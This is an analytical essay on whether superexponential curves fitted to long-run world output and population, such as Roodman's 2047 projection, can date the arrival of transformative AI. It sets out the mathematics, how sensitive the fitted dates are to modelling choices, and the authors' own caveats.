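# Can curves fitted to long-run economic growth date the arrival of transformative AI?

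## What is the objection to dating AI from past growth?

The objection is that a curve fitted to past growth summarises the past but doesn't include the causes that would let anyone date a future change. Several researchers have fitted such curves to gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, or to the matching record of world population. Statistical agencies publish GWP figures for recent decades, and historians have made rough estimates for earlier periods, in one series as far back as 10,000 BCE. Some of the curves follow the past closely and then shoot upwards around the middle of this century, which some people take as evidence about when artificial intelligence will transform the economy.

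### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy can grow because it has more people or because each person produces more. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), expresses GWP as world population times average income. Rising prices do not count as growth. In an example from Cold Takes' *What is Economic Growth?*, ten people on an island grow $200,000 worth of rice and beans one year, and twelve people grow $360,000 worth the next. Output in dollars is 1.8 times as high, but prices are 1.5 times as high, so the economy is 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2 times as large. The two extra farmers account for all of that 20% growth.

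In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. Doubling times make growth easier to compare across history. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, one growing at 3% in about 23, and one growing at 30% in under three. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Ten thousand years ago, it took around 3,000 years to double, according to the estimates Davidson uses. He warns that the data for such early times are highly uncertain, and that we can safely conclude only that growth was much slower.

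Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays fixed. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose two economies start at size 100 and each take 24 years to reach 200. One grows exponentially, while in the other the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

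| Size of economy | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 24 |
| 400 | 48 | 36 |
| 800 | 72 | 42 |
| 1,600 | 96 | 45 |
| 3,200 | 120 | 46.5 |

The two economies are the same size at year 0 and year 24, then diverge. The exponential economy keeps doubling every 24 years, while the other's doubling times in the last column (24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + ...) add up to 48, so its equation reaches infinity at year 48. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real economy can reach infinity, but the singularity gives a superexponential curve a specific date that an exponential curve lacks. Roodman's curve, which he fitted to GWP since 10,000 BCE, has a median singularity date of 2047. Growth would pass 30% a year, the level that Davidson calls explosive, well before a singularity.

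### What "transformative AI" means

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition with several ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists would do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.

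*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, and finds them all somewhat ambiguous. Two compare the change to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, a third refers to radical changes to society, welfare, wealth or power, and the fourth measures change by economically useful work, which sets only a lower bound. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, later made economic growth part of the term's meaning, defining it as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year. By her definition, transformative AI has not arrived until growth has jumped, whereas by Karnofsky's detailed one, machines that could do the work of scientists might qualify while the growth statistics still looked ordinary.

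### How Karnofsky uses the growth record

Karnofsky's "most important century" series is the best-known argument about AI to use the long-run growth record. He published it on his blog, Cold Takes, while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He argues that this century could be the most important in history because AI might automate scientific and technological progress. He calls such AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

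In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers the objection that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, that PASTA might mean 100% a year or more, and that "the world simply doesn't change that fast". He finds this view reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of dates of 2036 or earlier. But he replies that although growth looks stable on a graph that starts in 1950, it has mostly been accelerating over several thousand years. Extrapolating that acceleration gives explosive growth within decades.

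He also argues that steady growth is a strange thing to treat as the safe default. At 2% a year, as Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, works out, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, and the galaxy probably holds fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. So growth at the present rate is a phase that has to end some time, whether in stagnation, explosion or collapse. (This is a much weaker point than it may look. It puts a ceiling on steady growth thousands of years from now and leaves the next hundred years open.)

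Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* uses a feedback loop from growth economics to explain why growth sped up in the past. More ideas lead to more output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. In his toy example, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so it grows to eight units and feeds eight people, who then have one idea each. Later ideas help less, so each of these raises the harvest by only half, but the harvest still grows to about 205 units (8 × 1.5⁸).

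The loop then broke with the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as societies grow richer. Extra output went into higher incomes instead of more people. Karnofsky thinks this is why growth has been roughly constant in modern times. The post's title refers to an imaginary machine that copies people, which would restore the loop. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI could do the same, since more output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Economists disagree about how much of the historical record the loop explains.

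Karnofsky uses the growth record for a fairly modest purpose, to show that a radical change this century would not be absurd. The summary table in his *AI Timelines* puts it under "angles on the burden of proof", apart from the surveys and computing-cost estimates that he lists as sources of probabilities. His argument does not require a smooth curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* considers the possibility that history was a series of separate phases, each faster than the last, and concludes that the argument would survive in a weaker form. One side of Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate about AI and growth, argues similarly that past accelerations are reason enough to judge the case for 20% growth on its merits.

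### Fits, causes, projections and forecasts

The objection depends on the difference between a descriptive fit and a causal model. A descriptive fit is a curve chosen because it matches past data, whatever produced the data. A causal model represents what produces the outcome, so it can also be used to predict what would happen if one of the causes changed.

Roodman gives an example from the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. IHME, a widely reported American model, used a hump-shaped curve based on the experience of Wuhan and Italy. It fitted the early part of the curve to United States data and used the rest as its forecast. Critics complained that it had no epidemiological basis. It did not represent the virus passing from one person to another, which is where a causal model of an epidemic would begin. Without transmission, the model could not estimate what would happen if people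 halved their contacts, though it might still predict the next week's figures correctly.

A projection is a statement of what follows if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability attached or implied. "If GWP keeps following this equation, it reaches infinity around 2047" is a projection, and a person can accept the arithmetic while thinking the "if" very unlikely. Karnofsky's estimate of a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 is a forecast. Both causal models and descriptive fits can yield projections. Turning a projection into a forecast also requires a judgement about how likely the assumptions are to hold, which cannot be derived from the equation. This is true even if the model includes randomness and gives a range of dates with percentages, because those percentages are also conditional on the model.

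### The objection, step by step

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. The reason for accepting the curve is that it matches past GWP. Nobody first established what makes GWP grow and then derived the curve from that.
2. A match with past data does not show that the process behind the data will continue. Other curves may match about as well and part ways afterwards, and the process itself may change.
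3. Nothing in the data refers to AI. The data are a list of years with an estimate of world output beside each.
4. A model can date an AI transition only if there is good reason to expect its process to continue and something that ties the result to AI.
5. So the curve cannot date an AI transition.

The hardest part of the objection to dispute is that the growth data contain no direct information about AI. Someone who knew nothing about computers could fit the same equation to the same figures and get the same date. If every AI laboratory closed tomorrow, the date would not change until the closures affected gross world product (GWP). An estimate based on the cost of training AI systems would at least change with new information about chips.

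The other premises are easier to dispute. Roodman denies that the curve rests on fit alone. He points out that his basic equation is a special case of standard models in growth economics, and he thinks the complaint against the coronavirus curve does not apply so easily to his own. The warning that a pattern may not continue applies to every pattern, including 3% growth. Someone who rejects the long-run curve for this reason but assumes that the next fifty years will resemble the last fifty is also extending a trend, only a shorter one. The warning counts against a curve when there is a specific reason to think the process has changed, and the break in the population loop looks like such a reason.

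The word "cannot" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It might mean that the curve does not settle when transformative AI will arrive, which almost nobody would deny. Or it might mean that the curve should not change anyone's estimate of the date at all. The five steps do not quite establish this much stronger claim, since weak and indirect evidence can still be useful. For the most part, the objection also does not apply to Karnofsky's argument about the burden of proof, because he needs past accelerations as precedents, and they can serve as precedents without predicting a year.

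### Three claims that need separate support

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the claims that world growth will accelerate again, that AI will be the cause, and that it will happen by a particular year. Even careful writers put these claims side by side. Karnofsky cites the projection of explosive growth by 2043–2065 and remarks that it is "not too far from what my probabilities above suggest", although the projection is for gross world product and his probabilities are for the arrival of PASTA, AI that can automate scientific and technological advancement.

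Growth could accelerate without AI, as it did in the industrial revolution. The loop in *The Duplicator* requires more minds, but they don't have to be artificial. Roodman calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another economic explosion. That may well be good judgement, but it is based on his knowledge of technology, not on the GWP series.

AI could also arrive without explosive growth. Davidson estimates the probability of each separately. He gives a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplying the two gives his overall figure of at least 10% for explosive growth. His one-in-three lower bound is consistent with growth probably never reaching 30%, even if human-level AI arrives in time. He also gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world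 economy will double only about every 50 years.

Another difficulty is that a technology may not affect growth in the same decade it arrives. Open Philanthropy, explaining its use of "transformative AI", says that developments in AI might more or less lock in an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution well before that impact is felt. Similarly, the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come. A forecaster would have to subtract this delay from the date of explosive growth to date the AI behind it, and a curve fitted to GWP gives no estimate of the delay.

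## How does a curve fitted to past growth produce a date?

The date comes from an equation that makes an economy's growth rate depend on its size:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is gross world product (GWP), s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the growth exponent. When B is 0, y^B equals 1 at every size, so the growth rate stays at s and the economy grows exponentially. When B is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster. With B = 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold. In the earlier table of two economies, the superexponential one had B = 1, because its growth rate doubled whenever its size doubled. Some authors call any growth with B above 0 "hyperbolic", but strictly the word applies only to B = 1.

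### Why the equation reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his post, gives the solution. It is easiest to see by following 1/y^B instead of y. When B is above 0, 1/y^B shrinks towards zero as GWP grows, and the growth equation implies that it falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. (In calculus terms, dy/dt = s × y^(1+B), so the rate of change of y^(−B) is −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt, which simplifies to −s × B.)

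Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/y^B reaches zero, y is infinite. The time remaining is the present value of 1/y^B divided by its yearly fall. Since s × y^B is just the growth rate, this comes to:

years left = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

An economy growing at 3% a year reaches the singularity in 33 years if B is 1, 333 years if B is 0.1 and 3,333 years if B is 0.01. Any positive B, however small, eventually produces a singularity. If B is 0, there is no singularity, and if B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger.

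B and the present growth rate therefore determine the date. Fitting a curve to the whole historical record gives both. The present growth rate is calculated from the size of the economy, as s × y^B, rather than taken from recent statistics.

### Roodman's data and his random shocks

Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion. That is four million people times $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence in 1990 dollars. The series ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. His preferred version has only about three dozen figures, the first two 5,000 years apart and the last two nine years apart. Because the oldest figures are the least certain, he gave them about a third as much weight as the newest.

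A smooth curve through these points would ignore accidents such as the Black Death, which have lasting effects in this equation. A plague leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly than it otherwise would have. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted a similar equation to population. His method starts from each data point, predicts growth up to the next one and adds a single random error for the whole interval. When two points are 5,000 years apart, this leaves out the effect of a disaster in the first 100 years on growth in the remaining 4,900.

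Roodman wanted shocks that would feed into later growth. Informally, his model is:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The term δ (delta) is a constant gain or loss that does not depend on the size of the economy, such as the gradual loss of skills and equipment. A new shock changes y at every instant, and the changed y determines growth at the next instant. The mathematics for this is stochastic calculus, which economists had already used to price stock options. To keep the equations solvable, Roodman had to make the size of the shocks depend on B as well. He warns that this restriction may make the model misjudge how random economic history has been.

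For any starting GWP and any length of time, the model gives a probability distribution for GWP at the end of that time. Roodman looked for the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that made the recorded figures most probable, taking each figure as the starting point for the next. He also tested the method on artificial histories he generated with B set to 0.552. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

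With those values, the model can generate alternative histories. Roodman plotted twenty of them, all starting from a GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. One reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE. In a larger set of 10,000, the real GWP series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a good fit, but not a very strict test of timing, because the simulated takeoff dates are spread over thousands of years. The median date of infinity for histories starting in 10,000 BCE is 1527 CE, and Roodman gives that date a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

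### The 2047 estimate and its range

Starting instead from the known GWP of 2019 makes the date much more precise. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049, and half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median is 2031 to 2063. Roodman calls reaching infinity "explosion", which differs from explosive growth in Davidson's sense.

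Starting from 2019, the probability of never reaching infinity in Roodman's model is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, even though he had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable. Like all the model's probabilities, that figure is conditional on the equation being right.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Roodman's post argued that the randomness is a useful technical fix to a familiar model but adds no insight into whether an explosion is coming. This seems about right for the date, since the formula for the years left gives about 2044 with the same estimates of s and B and no shocks. The randomness is useful mainly because it lets Roodman attach error ranges to his estimates and check whether the recorded figures fall where the model implies they should.

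The ±16 years measures how precisely the data locate the median date. It is not a period in which the explosion would almost certainly happen, because individual futures have different shocks and can reach infinity earlier or later than the median. The range also assumes that the equation is correct. Roodman notes the same limitation in a footnote to his chart of 10,000 simulated paths, which includes random shocks and imprecise parameters but not "uncertainty about the correct structure of the model".

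Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data, and the results show how much the date depends on choices that the range does not account for.

| Years covered | Figures after 1950 | B | Median date of infinity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–2019 (preferred) | One per decade | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |
| 10,000 BCE–2019 | Annual | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
| 1 million BCE–2019 | One per decade | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
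| 1 million BCE–2019 | Annual | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |

Using annual figures after 1950, instead of one per decade, moves the median from 2047 to 2073, outside the 95% range of the preferred version. Roodman describes his preference for one figure per decade as mild, even though it makes a 26-year difference, but he has reasonable grounds for it. In annual data, an economy that has risen above its trend tends to fall back towards it, which can make the model underestimate the link between size and growth. The annual versions also did worse on his tests of fit.

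Roodman leaves out the figures before 10,000 BCE for a different reason. They span the emergence of language, after which ideas could spread much faster, so a single equation may not describe both periods. The million-year version with annual figures after 1950 also implies a 98% chance that humanity's economy, starting from its GWP in 1 million BCE, would never have taken off. He suggests that either humanity was very lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, and he thinks it is surely incomplete.

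Errors in the ancient figures affect the projected date less than one might expect, even if they change the shape of the curve. When Roodman scaled the whole series down, by a factor of about 2.7 for the earliest figures and about 1% for the latest, the median date moved only to 2050. When he scaled it up by the same amounts, the date moved only to 2043.

### Predicting the next figure

A curve can fit data well because someone chose it after seeing the data. A harder test is to fit it only to earlier figures and use it to predict later ones. Roodman did this for dates from 1600 to 2019. To predict gross world product in 1820, he fitted the model only to figures up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward. The actual figure was $741 billion, higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths.

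He then added the 1820 figure, refitted the model and predicted 1870. GWP was again surprisingly high, as it was in 1913, even though the data by then included a century of industrial growth. All three figures were above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. If the model were correct and the shocks independent, the chance of this happening at three given dates would be one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

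The four figures since 1990, by contrast, are all low, which means the world economy has grown more slowly than the model predicts from earlier history. In Roodman's technical paper, the run of low results goes back to 1960.

These runs are a bigger problem for the date than isolated misses would be. In the model, each shock is independent of the ones before it, so a slow decade should not make another slow decade more likely. But actual growth was above the model's predictions for a century and then below them for decades. When Roodman tested for this pattern in the fit to the full series, he found that the misses were so closely related that chance did not explain them well. In a simulation that starts in 2019, the recent slow growth nevertheless ends at once, and growth returns to the rate the model predicts for a $74 trillion economy.

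Another of Roodman's checks, which he ran in order to compare two sets of historical data, shows what this has already done to the date. When he stopped his preferred series in 2000, the median date of infinity was 2031. With the figures for 2010 and 2019 included, it is 2047. Over those 19 years, the time remaining fell only from 31 years to 28. (The other series, by the economist Brad De Long, gave 2022 when it too stopped in 2000. That year has passed without an explosion, though a median leaves half of the simulated futures still to come.)

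### What happens if the curve starts from actual growth?

A simplified calculation illustrates why the date moves so easily. It uses a smooth curve without shocks, so it is not a result from Roodman's full model.

The curve is a line that Roodman drew through the GWP figures on a chart, with infinity set at 2047. It reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, so GWP rises about 61-fold as the time left shrinks from ten years to one. This implies that B is about 0.56. Rearranging the formula for the years left then gives the growth rate at any point on the curve:

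growth rate t years before infinity = 1 ÷ (0.56 × t) ≈ 1.79 ÷ t

Growth reaches 30% a year when t is about 6, around 2041. This is the rate at a single moment, so growth over a full year would pass 30% slightly earlier. For 2019, when t is 28, the formula gives 1.79 ÷ 28, or about 6.4%. But GWP actually doubled from 2000 to 2019, growing about 3.65% a year on average. Like the hand-drawn line, Roodman's stochastic model overshoots, and its growth term gives about 7% for the 2019 GWP.

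Comparing the curve with some of the figures in Roodman's series helps explain how it can follow 12,000 years of data and still get the present growth rate so wrong.

| Year | GWP on the line ($ billion) | GWP in the data ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 CE | 37 | 78 |
| 1820 | 1,880 | 741 |
| 1950 | 8,600 | 5,318 |
| 2000 | 31,400 | 36,806 |
| 2019 | 79,400 | 73,640 |

The data rise about 46,000-fold over the whole period. On a chart with that range, the fitted curve looks close to the data even in 1820, when it is two and a half times too high. The curve is within 15% of the data in both 2000 and 2019, but it is below them in 2000 and above them in 2019, so it grows 2.5-fold while actual GWP only doubled. A curve can therefore be close to the level of GWP and still be far off on its growth rate, and the date at which it reaches infinity depends on the growth rate.

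Suppose we keep B at 0.56 but start the curve in 2019 from the actual GWP and growth rate. The time left becomes 1.79 ÷ 0.0365, or about 49 years, which moves the singularity from 2047 to 2068. This changes s, the constant for the overall pace, but not the relationship between size and acceleration.

We could also measure current growth in other ways. One is to require the curve itself to double between 2000 and 2019. A superexponential curve speeds up over that period, so it would have to be growing at about 4.5% by the end. Or we could use the last year of the series, in which GWP grew by 2.9%.

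| Source of the growth rate in 2019 | Growth in 2019 | Growth reaches 30% | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original curve | 6.4% | 2041 | 2047 |
| A curve that doubles from 2000 to 2019 | 4.5% | 2053 | 2059 |
| Average growth, 2000–2019 | 3.65% | 2062 | 2068 |
| Growth from 2018 to 2019 | 2.9% | 2075 | 2081 |

All four rows have the same B, so growth responds equally strongly to size in each. Their dates still span 34 years, which is wider than Roodman's 95% range. Changing B as well widens the span further. With average growth of 3.65% and the B of 0.43 that Roodman found using annual figures, the curve reaches infinity around 2083.

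The restarted curves also give no fixed date if growth stays where it is. At a steady 3.65%, the formula gives 49 years left in 2019 and would still give 49 years left in 2029 or 2039, so the predicted date would move back a year every year. The time left shrinks only if growth speeds up, which it has not done for decades in Roodman's data.

None of this makes 2068 a better forecast than 2047, because the slow stretch may be temporary. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The restarted curve also fits the past worse. Running it backwards from 2019 with average growth of 3.65% gives a GWP of about $4.1 trillion in 1820, more than five times the figure in the data. With B at 0.56, a smooth curve can match either the long climb since 10,000 BCE or the growth of the past two decades, but not both. Fitting the curve does not settle which of these is the better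 guide to the coming decades, so anyone who wants a date from it has to decide.

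## What do the authors of these models say they can be used for?

The authors mostly use these models to question whether steady growth will last, and several distrust the dates they produce. Roodman is especially cautious about his own. Others predicted an enormous change within a century, and one pair dated it to within ten years.

### Roodman's outside view

In his technical paper, Roodman calls the fit an "outside view", a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Forecasters who take an inside view reason from the details of the case, while those who take an outside view ignore most of those details and consider what has usually happened in similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky found that people judge more accurately when they add an outside view to their inside view.

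Roodman fits his curve to see whether a longer history gives any reason to doubt the inside view that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. There is a good case for that view. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100, and American output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman does not presume that the outside view, based on the longer history, should win. He thinks the conflict between the two views often helps a forecaster most.

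It is an unusual outside view, though, because it has so few similar cases to draw on. Someone estimating how long a building project will take can look up hundreds of finished ones, but the world economy has only one history, with at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years by Roodman's count. His probabilities therefore depend much more on the equation than on counting similar cases.

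### What Roodman makes of infinity

In his post, Roodman asks what to make of the fact that "good models of the past predict an impossible future". The simplest answer he considers is that a model can describe the past better than any other and still be wrong about the future, for instance if technology is approaching its limits. Writing in 2020, he contrasts the half century since the first Moon landing and the first commercial 747 flights with the previous half century of aeronautics. But he cannot tell whether growth has slowed for good or only paused for a century.

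He also offers what he calls a deeper answer, that a model that produces an infinity is being used outside the conditions it was good for. Newton's physics works well until objects approach the speed of light. Similarly, something economists can safely ignore at 3% growth might matter a great deal at 300%.

Roodman's equations treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps, each reaching the whole world instantly. Inventions actually take time to spread, and that delay would keep output finite, but Roodman admits that this makes little difference because output could still become "stupendously big". His models also fix in advance how investment responds to output, though people living through an economic explosion would surely revise such choices.

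The third candidate is nature. Roodman took a simulated economy that explodes and added a stock of natural resources, which renews at 0.1% a year and shrinks as production uses it up. The slow renewal at first makes the economy grow faster, so it takes off about 1,000 years earlier. Then the boom exhausts the resources and output falls to zero. Roodman hopes that this is unrealistic, and he chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation does not estimate when a collapse would happen or how likely it is. He uses it to argue that the infinities are not a good enough reason to reject all models of accelerating growth, since such a model does not have to end in infinity.

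He concludes that readers should take only a direction from the projections. If the long-term pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some sort. More generally, he thinks the human economy is unstable, so output might one day "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". He also doubts that the work has given him "much perspicacity".

### Infinity as a change of regime

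Roodman found support for his deeper answer in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), where Johansen and Sornette write that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare this change to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam.

A curve can still be used to predict a date even if its infinity isn't taken literally. Johansen and Sornette fitted superexponential curves to world population, world output and stock-market indices, and they expected the present era to end around 2052, give or take ten years. They got this range by refitting a curve with oscillations to versions of the population data that began or ended at different points. Seven of the eight versions roughly agreed, but the one that stopped in 1970 did not. A simpler curve without the oscillations gave 2078 for population,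 and they call dates from such simple fits "still not very reliable".

They are much vaguer about what would happen in 2052. They "attempt to guess" at several scenarios, including a severe recession as the environment declines, a gentle turn towards a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets. None of them involves AI. A change of regime could even mean that growth permanently stops accelerating, and the 2052 date would then be evidence against an AI-driven boom.

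It is also hard to see what would prove Johansen and Sornette wrong. World population growth peaked around 1970, which seems to contradict their curve. They reply that friction and the limits of a finite planet always round off a singularity, so the slowdown is a sign that the transition has already begun. They add that 80 years is only about 4% of the period they studied. This may be right, but they could then count both continued acceleration and its end as support for their theory.

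### Kremer's test and Hanson's prediction

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) tested the theory behind the feedback loop in *The Duplicator*, that population and technology drive each other's growth. If the theory is right, population growth should have been proportional to population size over most of history, and he found evidence that it was. In his abstract, he makes claims only about the past. According to Roodman, one of his estimates of the growth exponent used population figures only up to 1960, just before birth rates fell worldwide. Using Kremer's equation to predict a date therefore requires assuming that it still holds.

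In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divided history into phases of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, and forecast when a faster one might begin. Three months before the paper's first version, he posted a similar forecast in a short online message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998). His wording changed considerably between that message and the paper's final version in December 2000.

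| Version | Strength of the claim | When growth speeds up | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998, message | "may", "if history is a guide" | Within 50 years or so | One month to four years |
| May 2000, full paper | "will likely" | Within a century | Perhaps as short as two weeks |
| December 2000, abstract | "weakly suggests", "might appear" | Within a century | Days, not years |

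The last version projects the fastest growth but has the weakest wording. Even in May 2000, the "will likely" applies only if the reader takes the model of separate phases seriously and the next transition resembles the earlier ones. Still, Hanson meant it as a prediction. He announced a revision in March 2000 in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), where he said that in the paper he "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century.

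Hanson was much less confident about the year of the next transition. His dates ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on how he matched that transition to past ones. In his preferred version of the model, two of the six dates had already passed when he published them. When he used only data up to 1900, the model gave almost the same doubling time for the industrial phase as it did with the full data (6.4 years instead of 6.3), but it put the changeover to that phase in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that "timing estimates" seemed less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

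Another of his essays gives similar reason for caution. Four days before the message of June 1998, Hanson (1998) used a different model, based on the supply and demand for investment capital, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*. He wrote that historical trends suggested a switch to fast growth in about 150 years, whereas in the message he had read the past as pointing to a change in about 50.

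### What Karnofsky would say if the fit failed

In his note on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the historical record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth and says he is far from confident about it. He then considers what he would have to give up if better data ruled out accelerating growth.

If Roodman's account of past growth is wrong, his extrapolation would be undermined and someone would have to make a new one. Karnofsky guesses that the new one would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. The main rival account divides history into distinct phases, and he thinks nobody disputes that the modern phase has been far shorter than earlier ones, with far faster growth. If that phase could begin, another might begin now. Hanson's paper is the main attempt Karnofsky knows of to estimate when the next phase will start. Its projections are broadly similar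 to Roodman's, though growth might not reach fundamental limits until the next century. Karnofsky admits that there is no very strong reason to expect the phases to follow a regular pattern.

Other parts of his argument depend less on the fit. He thinks most growth models imply explosive growth if AI automates both research and the production of goods. Bad historical data would not change what those models imply, but it would give him less reason to trust them. His argument about the burden of proof requires only that growth accelerated in the past, whether smoothly or in jumps. He thinks jumps would make that argument a bit weaker, and he accepts that history may have been a mixture of the two.

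This reasoning is a much better defense of the claim that explosive growth is plausible than of any particular date. If the smooth curve fails and Hanson's phases replace it, the candidate dates spread over two centuries instead of falling within 16 years of 2047.

### How people repeat the 2047 date

In the technical paper's abstract, Roodman writes that an explosion is "all but inevitable, in a median year of 2047". This is the sentence most likely to mislead a hurried reader, because only its opening words, "The fit implies", show that the claim is conditional. In the post, Roodman more carefully says that explosion is all but inevitable "in the mathematical world of the best-fit model".

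Some readers did drop the condition. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who thought that the randomness added little summed up Roodman's conclusion as "infinite explosion will occur before 2047 with 50% probability". That turns a projection into a forecast, and one that Roodman thinks physically impossible. (The commenter did admit to having taken only a fairly casual look.)

In his note on Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that if the past pattern continues, the economy is "on track" to become infinite this century. The quotation marks are his, but even with them "on track" is generous, because the economy had for years been growing more slowly than the fitted curve.

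The blog (Roughly) Daily relayed the conclusion Roodman cares about most, which is that the world economy tends towards instability and the range of credible futures is wide.

### What the authors concede

Roodman has already largely conceded that the curve can't settle when transformative AI will arrive. His other results give further reason to distrust the exact year. When he fitted the same model to world population instead of GWP, the median explosion moved to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, presumably because birth rates have fallen. When he fitted it to GWP per person, the median simulated history starting in 10,000 BCE had exploded by 6600 BCE. He considers GWP the most suitable of these series, but he made that judgement before fitting the curve, and the date depends on it.

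He rejects the stronger objection that the pattern is no evidence at all, arguing that a curve that fits well may contain information about the future even if its projection is absurd. He also thinks that people who declare a complete break with the past may be adding an unnecessary assumption. Hanson calls his own results "fantastic", but points out that similar predictions would have seemed just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. Johansen and Sornette concede less, and stand by both the pattern and the decade it predicts.

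Roodman's claim about instability is easier to defend than a date but harder to use, because it is consistent with a boom, a collapse or some mixture of the two, none of which would have to involve AI. In the fitted equation, the instability and the date both come from a growth exponent above zero, so any reason to think that the equation no longer holds is a reason to doubt both. Roodman responds that standard growth models also become unstable once every input, including technology, depends on output. That is an argument about what causes growth, and it needs support other than the fitted curve.

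## What happened to the prediction for 13 November 2026?

The prediction failed decades before its date. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used two thousand years of population figures to calculate that the world's population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had. For early October 2026, their formula gives a population of about 1.7 trillion, while the real figure is a little over 8 billion.

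Nobody can check Roodman's 2047 date yet, but the 1960 curve has the same mathematical form and can be tested against more than sixty years of later data.

### People as a coalition against nature

The three authors worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They began with a population's "productivity", their word for its birth rate minus its death rate. Biologists usually assume that productivity falls as a population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The population then follows an S-shaped curve that levels off, which describes the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles reasonably well.

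Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be different because they can communicate, which lets them form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people would then make a stronger coalition and improve living conditions, so productivity might rise with numbers instead of falling.

They turned this idea into the same growth equation that Roodman later fitted to GWP, with people in place of dollars, and estimated the exponent from the data. Its solution was:

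population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ τ^0.99

Here τ (tau) is the number of years left until 2026.87. The growth exponent B is 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth is almost hyperbolic in the strict sense. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and the typical gap between curve and data was about 7%. They gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, which makes the exact day meaningless. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains that the day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

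### How confident were the authors?

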